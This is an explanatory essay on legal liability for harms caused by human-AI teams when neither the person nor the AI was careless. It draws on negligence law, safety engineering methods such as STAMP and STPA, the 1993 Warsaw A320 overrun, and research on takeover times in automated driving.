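# Harms from human-AI teams that no single party's negligence explains

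## When is a harm not explained by anyone's negligence?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task, such as a radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic program or a driver who supervises a car that steers itself. When such a team injures someone, lawyers and accident investigators usually start by looking for a careless person or firm, but there may not be one. The person can do the job as well as the profession expects, and the AI system can perform as well as its makers promised, yet the two together can still do harm that neither would have done alone. It is unclear how often this happens, and lawyers disagree about whether the victims are then left without a remedy.

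The Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, describes "liability gaps" in *AI and the Law* (2025) as cases in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes. It says the autonomy of these systems could create such gaps but won't necessarily do so. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, was more confident. In July 2026 it found "no conceptual reason" why negligence law could not deal with failures of AI, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *AI and liability* (2026). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a similar view of American law, under which manufacturers answer for defects and users for negligent use. On its account, these rules work well when the harm can fairly be traced to something a human did or failed to do. They are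 harder to apply when several subsystems interact in a way nobody foresaw, and a person working with an AI system can resemble such a case.

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides an American negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, and the injured person must prove that each is more likely than not. A negligence claim in English law has much the same parts.

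Duty concerns whom one must be careful towards, and American courts now define it so broadly that defendants seldom contest it. Most of the argument in human-AI cases is about breach, which means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care the court requires. The usual standard is reasonable care, and it is objective. A newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as a racing driver, and a firm cannot excuse itself by showing that its whole industry is lax. For doctors and lawyers, Choi explains, American courts use customary care instead, so a doctor breaches the standard only by departing from an established practice of the profession.

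Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was a reasonably foreseeable result of it. AI makes both harder to prove, because nobody may know why a system produced a given output. The Law Commission thinks a defendant might argue that an unpredicted output broke the chain of causation. Choi finds that argument weak, because a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls has created the danger, and only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

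Negligence is judged by conduct. A bad outcome, or a run of them, is evidence that someone was careless, but if a court finds that everyone took reasonable care, there was no negligence, however grave the injury. A non-negligent accident is one that happens even though everyone whose conduct a court judges took due care. Under English law, the person who suffers the loss then usually bears it, unless someone had promised a particular result, according to *UKJT consultation*, a note by the law firm CMS on the taskforce's draft.

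One exception is strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay, however well built the fence is. The best-known modern form of strict liability covers defective products. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a consumer need only show that the product was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury. A design is defective if it is legally too dangerous, usually because a safer one was feasible. The feasibility condition reintroduces reasonableness, and Choi observes that this is why most American product liability now resembles negligence.

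### Whose fault can it be?

The developer builds the AI system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the operator is the person who works with it. For a diagnostic tool, these might be a software company, a hospital and a clinician. Real supply chains have more steps. The Law Commission lists separate steps for gathering data, training a model, adapting it to a task, building software around it, testing it, releasing it and monitoring it, and a different firm may carry out each.

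An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it cannot owe or breach a duty. Nor can a hospital be vicariously liable for it, as an employer can be for a negligent employee. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasons that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable to begin with. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a California statute, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence on its own. Removing that defence does not make a party negligent if it breached no duty.

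In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acting as mock jurors each read two accident stories and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 percent put part of it on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked for a new division. Blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the verdicts that had first blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Every story included people whose conduct was open to criticism, so the experiment does not show how jurors divide fault when everyone was careful. It does give some reason to distrust a verdict that blames a person for an accident involving an AI system.

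When engineers say an AI system "meets the standard", they usually mean a performance benchmark, such as a maximum number of errors on a test set. A lawyer can only mean the developer's duty to take care in designing, testing and releasing the system. A developer can fulfil that duty and still miss the benchmark, or be careless and reach it by luck.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up. A clinician and an AI tool each read the same 1,000 scans, of which 950 show common conditions and 50 show rare ones. Suppose competent practice in this field produces up to 65 errors per 1,000 scans, and the hospital and the developer both use that figure as their benchmark.

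| Errors | 950 common cases | 50 rare cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 57 | 5 | 62 |
| Tool alone | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Clinician using the tool | 29 | 40 | 69 |

The clinician and the tool each pass when tested alone but fail as a team. The clinician finds the rare scans puzzling and defers to the tool on every one, so all 40 of its mistakes there go through. On the common scans, she lets the tool's 19 mistakes stand and overrides it in 10 cases where it was right. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research across several fields, describes both of these familiar errors in teams that swing between approving a system's output without checking it and rejecting a system that is accurate.

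The total doesn't show which patients are harmed. The tool cuts the clinician's errors on common conditions from 57 to 29 but raises her errors on rare ones from 5 to 40, so at least 35 patients with rare conditions received a wrong reading that she would have got right unaided. The problem is entirely in how the two divide the work. If the tool had decided the common cases and the clinician the rare ones, they would have made 24 errors in total.

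A court would judge each error separately, because a patient who sues complains about one scan and no legal rule gives doctors a quota of 65 mistakes. Whether an error was careless does not depend on whether it falls within that quota. The benchmark approximates what competent practice tends to produce, and it is useful mainly because hospitals and regulators approve tools and staff on such figures, one component at a time. Researchers who study joint cognitive systems, meaning people and machines analysed as one unit that perceives, decides and acts, would measure the 69. A negligence court has only the clinician, the hospital and the developer before it.

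### Was someone careless after all?

A strong objection is that someone in this story was careless. The clinician reads 45 of the 50 rare scans correctly by herself, yet she relied on the tool in exactly the cases where she was the better reader. If she had written down her own opinion before looking at the tool's, she would have disagreed with it in most of the cases it got wrong. The lawyer Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that some tools pick up patterns no human eye can see, so a clinician cannot check them. This clinician does not have that defence, because she can read most of the rare scans correctly without the tool.

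Her better defence is what she knew. If the developer published only the overall figures, she knew that the tool made 59 errors to her 62, and asking it about scans that baffled her was a sensible policy. People are also poor judges of where their own competence ends, as Ahmed and colleagues note. The Law Commission asks whether a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation and turns out to be wrong might be in breach for doing so, which is a serious question where the evidence favours the AI. It does not settle when a doctor should depart from a recommendation.

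Whether the clinician was negligent also depends on the standard of care. If her colleagues all defer to the tool on puzzling scans, she meets a customary-care standard by doing the same. Under an ordinary reasonable-care standard, a jury could decide that the whole profession's custom was unreasonable.

The hospital is the more promising defendant. It tested the clinician and the tool separately but never tested them together. Htin proposes treating this kind of omission as negligent in itself, so that a deployer would be in breach if it put a human "in the loop" without designing the work around what people can actually do and without training them for the system's failures. Courts have not adopted this as a general rule, but a claimant could make the same argument under the existing standard, where courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would remove.

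A test could have missed the problem if the hospital had looked only at totals. With a true error rate of 6.9 percent, the number of errors in a fresh sample of 1,000 scans has a standard deviation of about eight, so roughly one trial in three would produce 65 or fewer errors, and the pair would pass. A hospital that sorted the results by type of case would have seen 40 errors in 50 cases of one type and stopped at once, but it would have needed a reason to sort them that way.

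Whether the example is a non-negligent accident depends on whose conduct a court examines and what it compares that conduct with. The clinician looks careful compared with colleagues who do the same. The hospital looks careful compared with others that approve tools based on overall accuracy, but not compared with one that studies how its clinicians and software perform together. As hospitals learn to run such studies, approving a tool without one may become negligent.

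### Four situations that look alike

The misread scans look the same from the outside under several quite different sets of facts, which writers on AI liability sometimes treat as one "gap".

Suppose the developer's own tests had shown 40 errors in 50 rare cases, but the sales material gave only the overall figure. Or suppose the hospital bought the tool to halve the reading time and left the clinician no chance to form her own view. In either case, the careless party is someone outside the team who chose, combined or staffed it. This is ordinary negligence, even though the clinician is blameless and the tool performs to its benchmark, but anyone who looks only at the clinician and the tool will miss it. The remaining difficulty is whether the careless party owed the patient a duty of care. The Law Commission expects a healthcare provider to owe its patients this duty, but is much less sure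 about a firm that prepared data several steps earlier.

In another version, the developer skimped on testing but nobody can prove it. The patient would have to explain why the system gave the output it did, which requires expensive experts and technical records that the developer may protect as trade secrets. Since the developer was negligent and only the proof is missing, the natural remedy is a rule of evidence. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027, proposes that courts presume a product defective, unless the producer shows otherwise, in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. Htin would go further and presume the developer negligent whenever an AI system causes a harm that no one can explain. Such presumptions would also make some careful developers liable, because they could not prove their care.

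A third possibility is that several parties were each slightly careless. The clinician hurried, the hospital cut the training from two days to one, and the developer's warning about unusual scans was vague. In a sense, no single party's negligence explains the result, but the law has long had ways to assign liability in such cases. English courts can apply the doctrine of material contribution when several parties each breached a duty and no single breach was necessary or sufficient for the harm. It may then be enough that a party's breach contributed materially to the harm. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not extend to AI. American states divide damages among the parties at fault, and some also apply joint and several liability. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1 percent at fault for a $100,000 injury can collect the remaining $99,000 from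 a defendant who is also only 1 percent at fault, if the other defendant has no money.

"Slightly careless" is ambiguous, though. If the hurry, the short training and the vague warning each fell below reasonable care, there were three breaches. But if each was within the range of what reasonable people do, the small shortfalls do not add up to a breach by anybody.

In the strict case, nobody was careless. The Law Commission gives an example involving a single machine, a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, even though its makers tested it exhaustively and it meets every applicable standard. The injury is probably foreseeable in law, because even a very small risk can be. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they are not in breach, and a negligence claim fails. The Commission also describes a case closer to the clinician's, in which a system has an undetected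 bias in its training data. The developer tested the system fully, and the users, who reasonably did not know of the flaw, allowed the harm by following the system. The Commission is rightly cautious, saying only that everyone "might seem" to have acted reasonably.

The invented example qualifies only if several conditions hold at once. The 50 rare scans must have looked merely odd, each in its own way, so that neither the developer nor the hospital had reason to count them as a group. The clinician must have had no warning that the tool was weak on them. And a trial of the clinician and the tool together must either have been more than a reasonable hospital would undertake or have found no problem. Each condition is plausible, but together they require much more than that the human and the AI both passed their tests.

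Someone may still be liable for a harm that nobody's negligence explains. An English hospital owes its patients a duty of safe treatment that it cannot delegate, and the taskforce thinks it would probably be liable for harm done by an AI system within that duty, even if it was not negligent in using the system. A patient whose condition the software misread in hospital might therefore be compensated, but someone misled by the same software on their phone at home would have no hospital to sue. The Law Commission points out that many harms that humans cause each other already bring no liability, so a gap in liability has to be shown to be unsatisfactory as well as real.

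## How can sound parts make an unsafe combination?

The hospital in the invented example tested its clinician and its tool separately, but together they did worse than either had alone. Engineers and psychologists saw this kind of result in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants long before hospitals used AI, and most of their explanations apply here too.

### One unit instead of two

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field of cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, study the person and the machine together. They call a system cognitive if it can change its behaviour based on experience to keep things in order. Both a pilot with an autopilot and a whole airline fit that definition. The field's basic unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, and its central idea is co-agency, according to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*.

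An analyst who thinks in terms of co-agency starts from what a person and a machine have to achieve together, which in the invented example is a correct reading of a scan, and asks how the two of them produce it or fail to. The more usual approach treats them as two parties exchanging messages across a screen, and asks whether the display is legible and whether the user understood it. In the example, the display was legible and the clinician knew exactly what the tool's reading was. She still did worse on the rare scans than she would have alone, because having the tool there changed how she worked.

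Hollnagel and Woods contrast this with an older habit of listing what machines and people each do well, then dividing the work accordingly. They object that such lists treat the machine as a substitute for a person at one step of a job, as if the rest of the job would stay the same. The lists can still help, since giving the tool the common scans and the clinician the rare ones would have prevented most of the pair's errors. But somebody would first have to sort the scans, which is a new task with errors of its own, and a clinician who never saw common scans might get worse at recognising rare ones.

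The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still rely on those operators for the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely run the process by hand lose the skill, and people are bad at spending hours watching for something that almost never happens. Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), expects AI to make such problems worse in chemical plants. Operators there already spend much of their time supervising automated controls, and she thinks many of their errors come from confusion about the state of the plant.

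### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in some technologies. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes and critiques the theory. Perrow looked at two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, so operators cannot see what is happening or cannot make sense of it in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it matters.

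Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have some accidents whatever anyone does, and that society should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. Safety devices don't solve the problem, because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

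Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties but reject Perrow's pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means backups and duplicate checks. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, loosen the coupling or design plugs that fit only the right socket, and these measures often make a system simpler. Dulac and colleagues also criticise Perrow for assuming that something has to break before an accident can start.

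This seems right as a reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but Dulac and colleagues concede a weaker claim, that nobody can usually predict every way a complex system might go wrong. The disagreement matters for negligence. If Perrow is right, some harms will occur despite all reasonable care. His critics believe careful analysis can rule out whole classes of accident, which would make a firm that skipped the analysis start to look careless.

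### Safety as control

In her slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, Leveson distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from component-interaction accidents, in which each part can work as specified and the harm comes from how the parts interact. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software worked exactly as its programmers had intended and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

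Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and needs a model of the process's current state. For a person, this is a mental model, and for a program it may be a few variables. The controller has to keep the process within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when the parts interact in a way that breaks a limit, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. Making each part more reliable doesn't help if the model is wrong.

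Leveson's 2026 article presents this as an extension of older methods, since valves still fail and engineers still have to plan for that. She objects that the traditional tools start from something breaking or deviating, but software hardly ever breaks. Instead, it carries out its instructions in circumstances its developers did not consider. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adds mismatched timing and poor coordination between people and automation as sources of the same kind of accident.

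### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the crash in their methods handbook as an example of an accident in which no component failed.

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground by directing engine thrust forwards. They are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software blocked them until its sensors indicated a landing. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the sensors had to detect at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing-gear leg. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to help slow an aircraft, would also open if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

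The pilots had heard reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right landing-gear leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the pilots believed they were down, but the software treated the aircraft as still flying. They selected reverse thrust, but it was blocked and they could not override the block. The spoilers also stayed shut, and the wheel brakes started working only about four seconds after the left leg came down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

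STAMP fits this well. Two controllers had contradictory models of the same aircraft, and the pilots could not correct the software's.

The Polish commission nevertheless gave the cause as the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions", and said the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual also contributed. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, and the limit was 10. The cockpit instruments showed the tailwind and the pilots discussed the changing wind, but they continued when they could still have abandoned the landing. Some of the failings were other people's. The control tower's wind data were out of date, and three tyres were badly worn. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots of extra speed in windshear, compared with 15 in Airbus's, and its tables did not show how much more runway a faster landing would need.

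A rough calculation shows how much the software may have mattered. The aircraft covered 755 metres between its first and second touchdowns, and the commission estimated that it needed about 310 more metres of runway to stop. Nine more seconds of spoilers and reverse thrust might well have prevented the overrun. But the commission also calculated that the excess ground speed had lengthened the rollout by around 40 percent, so landing at the normal speed might have prevented it too.

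Höhl and Ladkin (1997) asked of each event in the commission's report whether the accident would have happened without it. The embankment and the runway surface were both causes by this test, yet the commission had listed neither as one. The Polish authorities were responsible for both, and also produced the report. Höhl and Ladkin think commentators who called the braking software the main cause were probably wrong. When an accident needed a dozen conditions, they see no sound way to call one more necessary than the others.

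The Warsaw accident is good evidence that working parts can combine badly, but not that harm can happen without negligence. The plane landed with nearly twice the permitted tailwind, and a court could find plenty to criticise in that.

### Finding the combination in advance

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding such combinations before they hurt anyone. Leveson and Thomas set it out in four steps. Suppose a nurse looks after twelve patients at night, using an AI tool that gives each patient a risk score based on the latest recorded pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. The nurse takes these measurements, and does so more often for patients with high scores.

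The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying of a decline that staff could have treated. They then describe the hazard, a state of the whole system that could lead to that loss, such as "a deteriorating patient goes unexamined for more than 30 minutes." A description like "the tool misses a case" would not work, because it blames one component before the analysis has begun. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint: staff must examine a deteriorating patient within 30 minutes.

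Next they draw the control structure. The nurse acts on the patient by treating him or calling the emergency team, and gets feedback from the measurements, the patient's appearance and the score. The hospital controls the nurse through staffing and procedures. The drawing shows that the score depends on the measurements, and that how often the nurse takes measurements depends on the score. Neither the tool's specification nor the nurse's job description would show this loop.

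The analysts then take each action and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recognise four ways.

| Way of being unsafe | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The nurse does not call the emergency team for a deteriorating patient |
| Taking it | The nurse calls the team to a stable patient while another needs it |
| Taking it too early, too late or out of order | The nurse calls an hour after the decline began |
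| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The nurse ends close observation before the patient has recovered |

Finally, they work out how each of these could come about. In one scenario for the call that never happens, a patient looks well at midnight and has a low score, so the nurse puts him on four-hourly checks and gives her time to sicker people. At one o'clock he begins to decline, but the tool recalculates from the midnight measurements and the score stays low. At two the nurse glances at the screen, sees the low score and moves on. Her policy was sensible and the tool followed its specification, but the low score led her to measure less often, and without new measurements the score stayed low.

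The remedy is inexpensive. The tool could display the age of its measurements, or the hospital could set a maximum interval between checks, whatever the score. A hospital that had done this analysis would struggle to argue afterwards that the accident was unforeseeable.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) tried the method on AI systems and found that the third step needed little change, although whether an action came "too late" often depended more on how people worked together than on elapsed time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because an AI system can act much faster than its human supervisor.

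How well STPA works is less certain than its advocates suggest. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation it had found everything the older methods found, and more. In 2026 Leveson was more reserved when comparing it with HAZOP, the most common method in the chemical industry, which looks for deviations such as a pipe with no flow. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones often have weaknesses. She thinks the best one concerned a fertiliser plant where an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions before opening but missed a requirement for closing one valve. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

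Even a method that finds more scenarios may not prevent more accidents. STPA is deliberately a worst-case analysis, so it lists things that could go wrong without estimating their likelihood. A hospital with 200 scenarios still has to choose which ones to fix. A court weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk would also want to know how likely the harm was.

### Testing the pair

An experiment can supply some of the missing numbers. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo propose measuring how a person and a machine perform together as the situation gets harder, partly to predict how they would handle untested cases. With Woods, they describe one such experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

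In that experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both. They performed well if they reported high concern for the real emergencies and low concern for the other cases.

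Participants were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of 100 percent means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger drop means they were more worried about patients who weren't having an emergency than about those who were. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

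Nurses found some cases easy that the algorithm handled poorly, but they lost this advantage when its prediction was misleading. The difference in strengths had seemed a promising basis for complementarity, in which a pair does better than either member alone. Follow-up analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. If so, telling nurses to be more careful would not have helped much. The researchers do not attribute the result to laziness or to nurses knowingly leaving the decision to the algorithm.

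Nearly all the participants, however, were students judging old cases with nobody's life at stake. The largest losses also come from the most misleading predictions. The experiment measures how badly a pair can do, but a hospital would also need to know how often its own tool's predictions are that misleading. Testing strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately would at least have exposed the clinician's problem with the rare scans. The researchers admit that such tests are slow and expensive, and whether the law should require them is a separate question.

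### Does "the system did it" explain anything?

A sceptic could say that this approach only redescribes accidents. Because STAMP defines an accident as the result of a broken constraint, an analyst can draw a control structure for any disaster, find a missing constraint and call that the cause. "Inadequate control" would then explain a crash about as well as "insufficient safety" does.

The complaint is fair against vague uses of the idea, but it has less force when the analyst names a particular connection that someone could have changed. Höhl and Ladkin's test can handle the claim "The pilots could not override the block on reverse thrust", because one can ask what would have happened with an override. It cannot handle "The system was too complex", because nobody can say what the same landing would have looked like without the complexity. An even better test is whether the idea correctly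 predicts what happens. The nursing experiment could have shown that misleading predictions did no harm to people who were good at the task, but it showed that they did.

When Leveson blames the system, she tends to hold its designers responsible, despite the other worry, that blaming the system lets them off. She calls operator error a symptom of a system that needs redesigning, and objects when people design systems in which error is inevitable and then blame the operator. In her 2026 model, every controller, including managers, has responsibilities for which they are accountable. Leveson and Thomas count courts and regulators among the controls that keep a system safe.

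Her account of the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in 2014 is a good example. The protective equipment worked as designed. One device closed to keep liquid out of the flare, the pipe that burns off waste gas, and so trapped gas in a reactor where the pressure was already rising. But she also reports that the operators had no training in starting up the plant and had written their own instructions, which no safety expert reviewed. The catalyst had changed over the years without new tests, and it had already caused incidents at other Shell sites. No hardware failed, but a lawyer could still have argued negligence on several grounds.

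Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, goes further in defence of operators. He argues that what people do usually makes sense to them at the time, given their knowledge and goals, and that an investigator's job is to find out why. He still wants the people involved to be accountable, by giving an honest account and helping to prevent a repetition, which he considers more useful than punishment.

That may well produce safer hospitals and airlines, but it does little for an injured patient who needs money. It also isn't the legal test, since a decision can make sense to the person who makes it and still fall below reasonable care. If we excuse pilots on these grounds, we have to excuse engineers too. The A320's designers had a good reason to block reverse thrust in the air, because any looser rule would have raised the risk of reversers opening in flight.

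An accident on record does change what a reasonable engineer should foresee, though. In 2012, eighteen years after the Warsaw report came out, a Tupolev Tu-204 landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches on its landing gear did not register its weight. The pilots thought the thrust reversers had opened as usual, so they increased engine power to stop sooner. The reversers were still shut, and the aircraft accelerated and eventually hit a highway embankment.

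## Why do handoffs between AI and people fail?

A handoff is a transfer of control or of an unfinished task between a person and an AI system. Most of the research concerns cases in which the AI returns a task it cannot handle. The AI must recognize that it has reached its limit, alert the person and pass on the state of the task. The person must then understand the situation and take control. Any of these steps can fail even when the AI follows its specification and the person follows the instructions. Whether nobody is at fault for the resulting harm depends largely on whether someone could have designed a better handoff at reasonable cost.

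### Detecting the limit

Researchers have studied handoffs most in driving, because carmakers have to decide how many seconds of warning to give. A car with Level 2 automation steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals.

In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in Chengdu. At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, so neither gave a warning. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) traces concern about this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. Such a machine, like the A320's braking software in Warsaw,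 cannot detect when its model of the world is wrong.

A Level 2 car that gives no warning has arguably met its requirements, since the driver is supposed to be watching, and drivers do often act first. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They studied 6,206 of these closely, leaving out planned manoeuvres such as turns. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6 percent of cases. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and braking often switches the assistance off.

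Better detection may need better sensors or more training data, which can be expensive. A cheaper precaution is to restrict the automation to roads and speeds where it detects hazards reliably. A carmaker that knew its car could not detect traffic cones would have trouble justifying automated driving through roadworks.

### How long does a driver need?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or the event that made a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds.

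Some improvements would be easy to make. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, although only a handful of studies made that comparison. They were also one second faster on their second takeover, so a practice run might help new owners. The experiments don't show whether that benefit would last for months.

Averages also hide the drivers who are most likely to crash. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, an experiment with Level 3 automation, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to take over, but the slowest took 16.3. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may react differently on a real road. In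 *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles.

A driver who touches the controls has also only started to take over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides each of 540 takeovers into two parts. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to get the vehicle under control, though this second part took 21.2 seconds in the worst case. The averages add up to about seven seconds, the warning researchers commonly give a distracted driver, so an average driver would get the car under control just as the time ran out.

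Wang and Zhou's road data include 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off and control passed to the driver. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

The 78.5 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because it would include some safe takeovers. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the driver can avoid a crash by slowing at 1.7 metres per second squared. But the time to collision keeps falling at first unless the driver slows by more than 3.3 metres per second squared, which is the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. A driver who brakes at 2.5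 stops closing with 10 metres to spare, yet the takeover would count towards the 78.5 percent because the time to collision first dips to about 2.8 seconds. The data also cannot show what would have happened if the car had kept control.

The danger often continues to grow after the driver has begun to respond, so Wang and Zhou recommend assessing the need for braking support throughout the seconds after a transfer of control. Both cars in the Chengdu tests switched off lane-keeping as soon as they warned that they were leaving the lane, so drivers lost the car's help when they needed it most. Leaving some support on until the driver has steadied the car seems an obvious improvement, although designers would have to make sure it did not work against the driver's steering.

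### One crash, second by second

The Chengdu researchers based one of their tests on a motorway crash in October 2022. A Level 2 car following a route to the driver's destination moved itself onto an exit ramp but did not slow down for the curve. The table gives its log for the last five seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | The assistance was steering and controlling the speed | 111 km/h |
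| 2.4 | The car stopped steering, without a warning | 111 km/h |
| 1.75 | The remaining assistance switched off and the car left its lane | 111 km/h |
| 0.75 | The driver braked and steered | 104 km/h |
| 0 | The car hit the guardrail | 87 km/h |

If the car had sounded an alarm the instant it stopped steering, the driver would have had 2.4 seconds before the crash. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people who were doing nothing else needed an average of 2.46 seconds to take over. An attentive driver with an average reaction time would therefore have touched the controls at about the moment of impact. The actual driver reacted sooner, 1.65 seconds after the steering stopped, and still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

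Warnings were even shorter in the track tests, where cars drifting out of a curve gave notice between 0.47 and 0.79 seconds before leaving the lane. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds when there is an obstacle ahead. They added the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when their own test drivers took over. This minimum is weak because many drivers exceed the 2.72-second average, and because the researchers had told the test drivers to step in once a collision was no more than two seconds away.

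Liang and colleagues allow drivers more time. They subtracted drivers' takeover times from the warning times that earlier studies recommended, which left an average margin of 6.0 seconds. With 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself, the total is 8.65 seconds, during which a car at 111 km/h covers about 267 metres.

A car would need very good sensors to identify a cardboard box at that distance. But the car had chosen the exit ramp itself to follow its route. It could have slowed down before the curve or told the driver to take over well ahead of it, probably without any new hardware. The maker would struggle to call this crash unavoidable. The driver is open to criticism as well, since anyone watching the road could see the car was entering a ramp at 111 km/h. Li and colleagues think the driver relied too much on the automation.

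### Why not warn earlier?

The Level 3 driver is the better candidate for an accident that is nobody's fault, because the law or the manufacturer may have allowed her to look away from the road. Suppose her car gives seven seconds' warning, but she needs ten, and it crashes before she is ready to take over. She responded as soon as she could, and the carmaker gave the warning time that many researchers use.

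Giving every driver 20 seconds' warning would help her but might endanger other people. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven. Another study found that they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues explain that a driver who is warned very early may see no danger and think the alarm is false. They also cite a finding that seven seconds is too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

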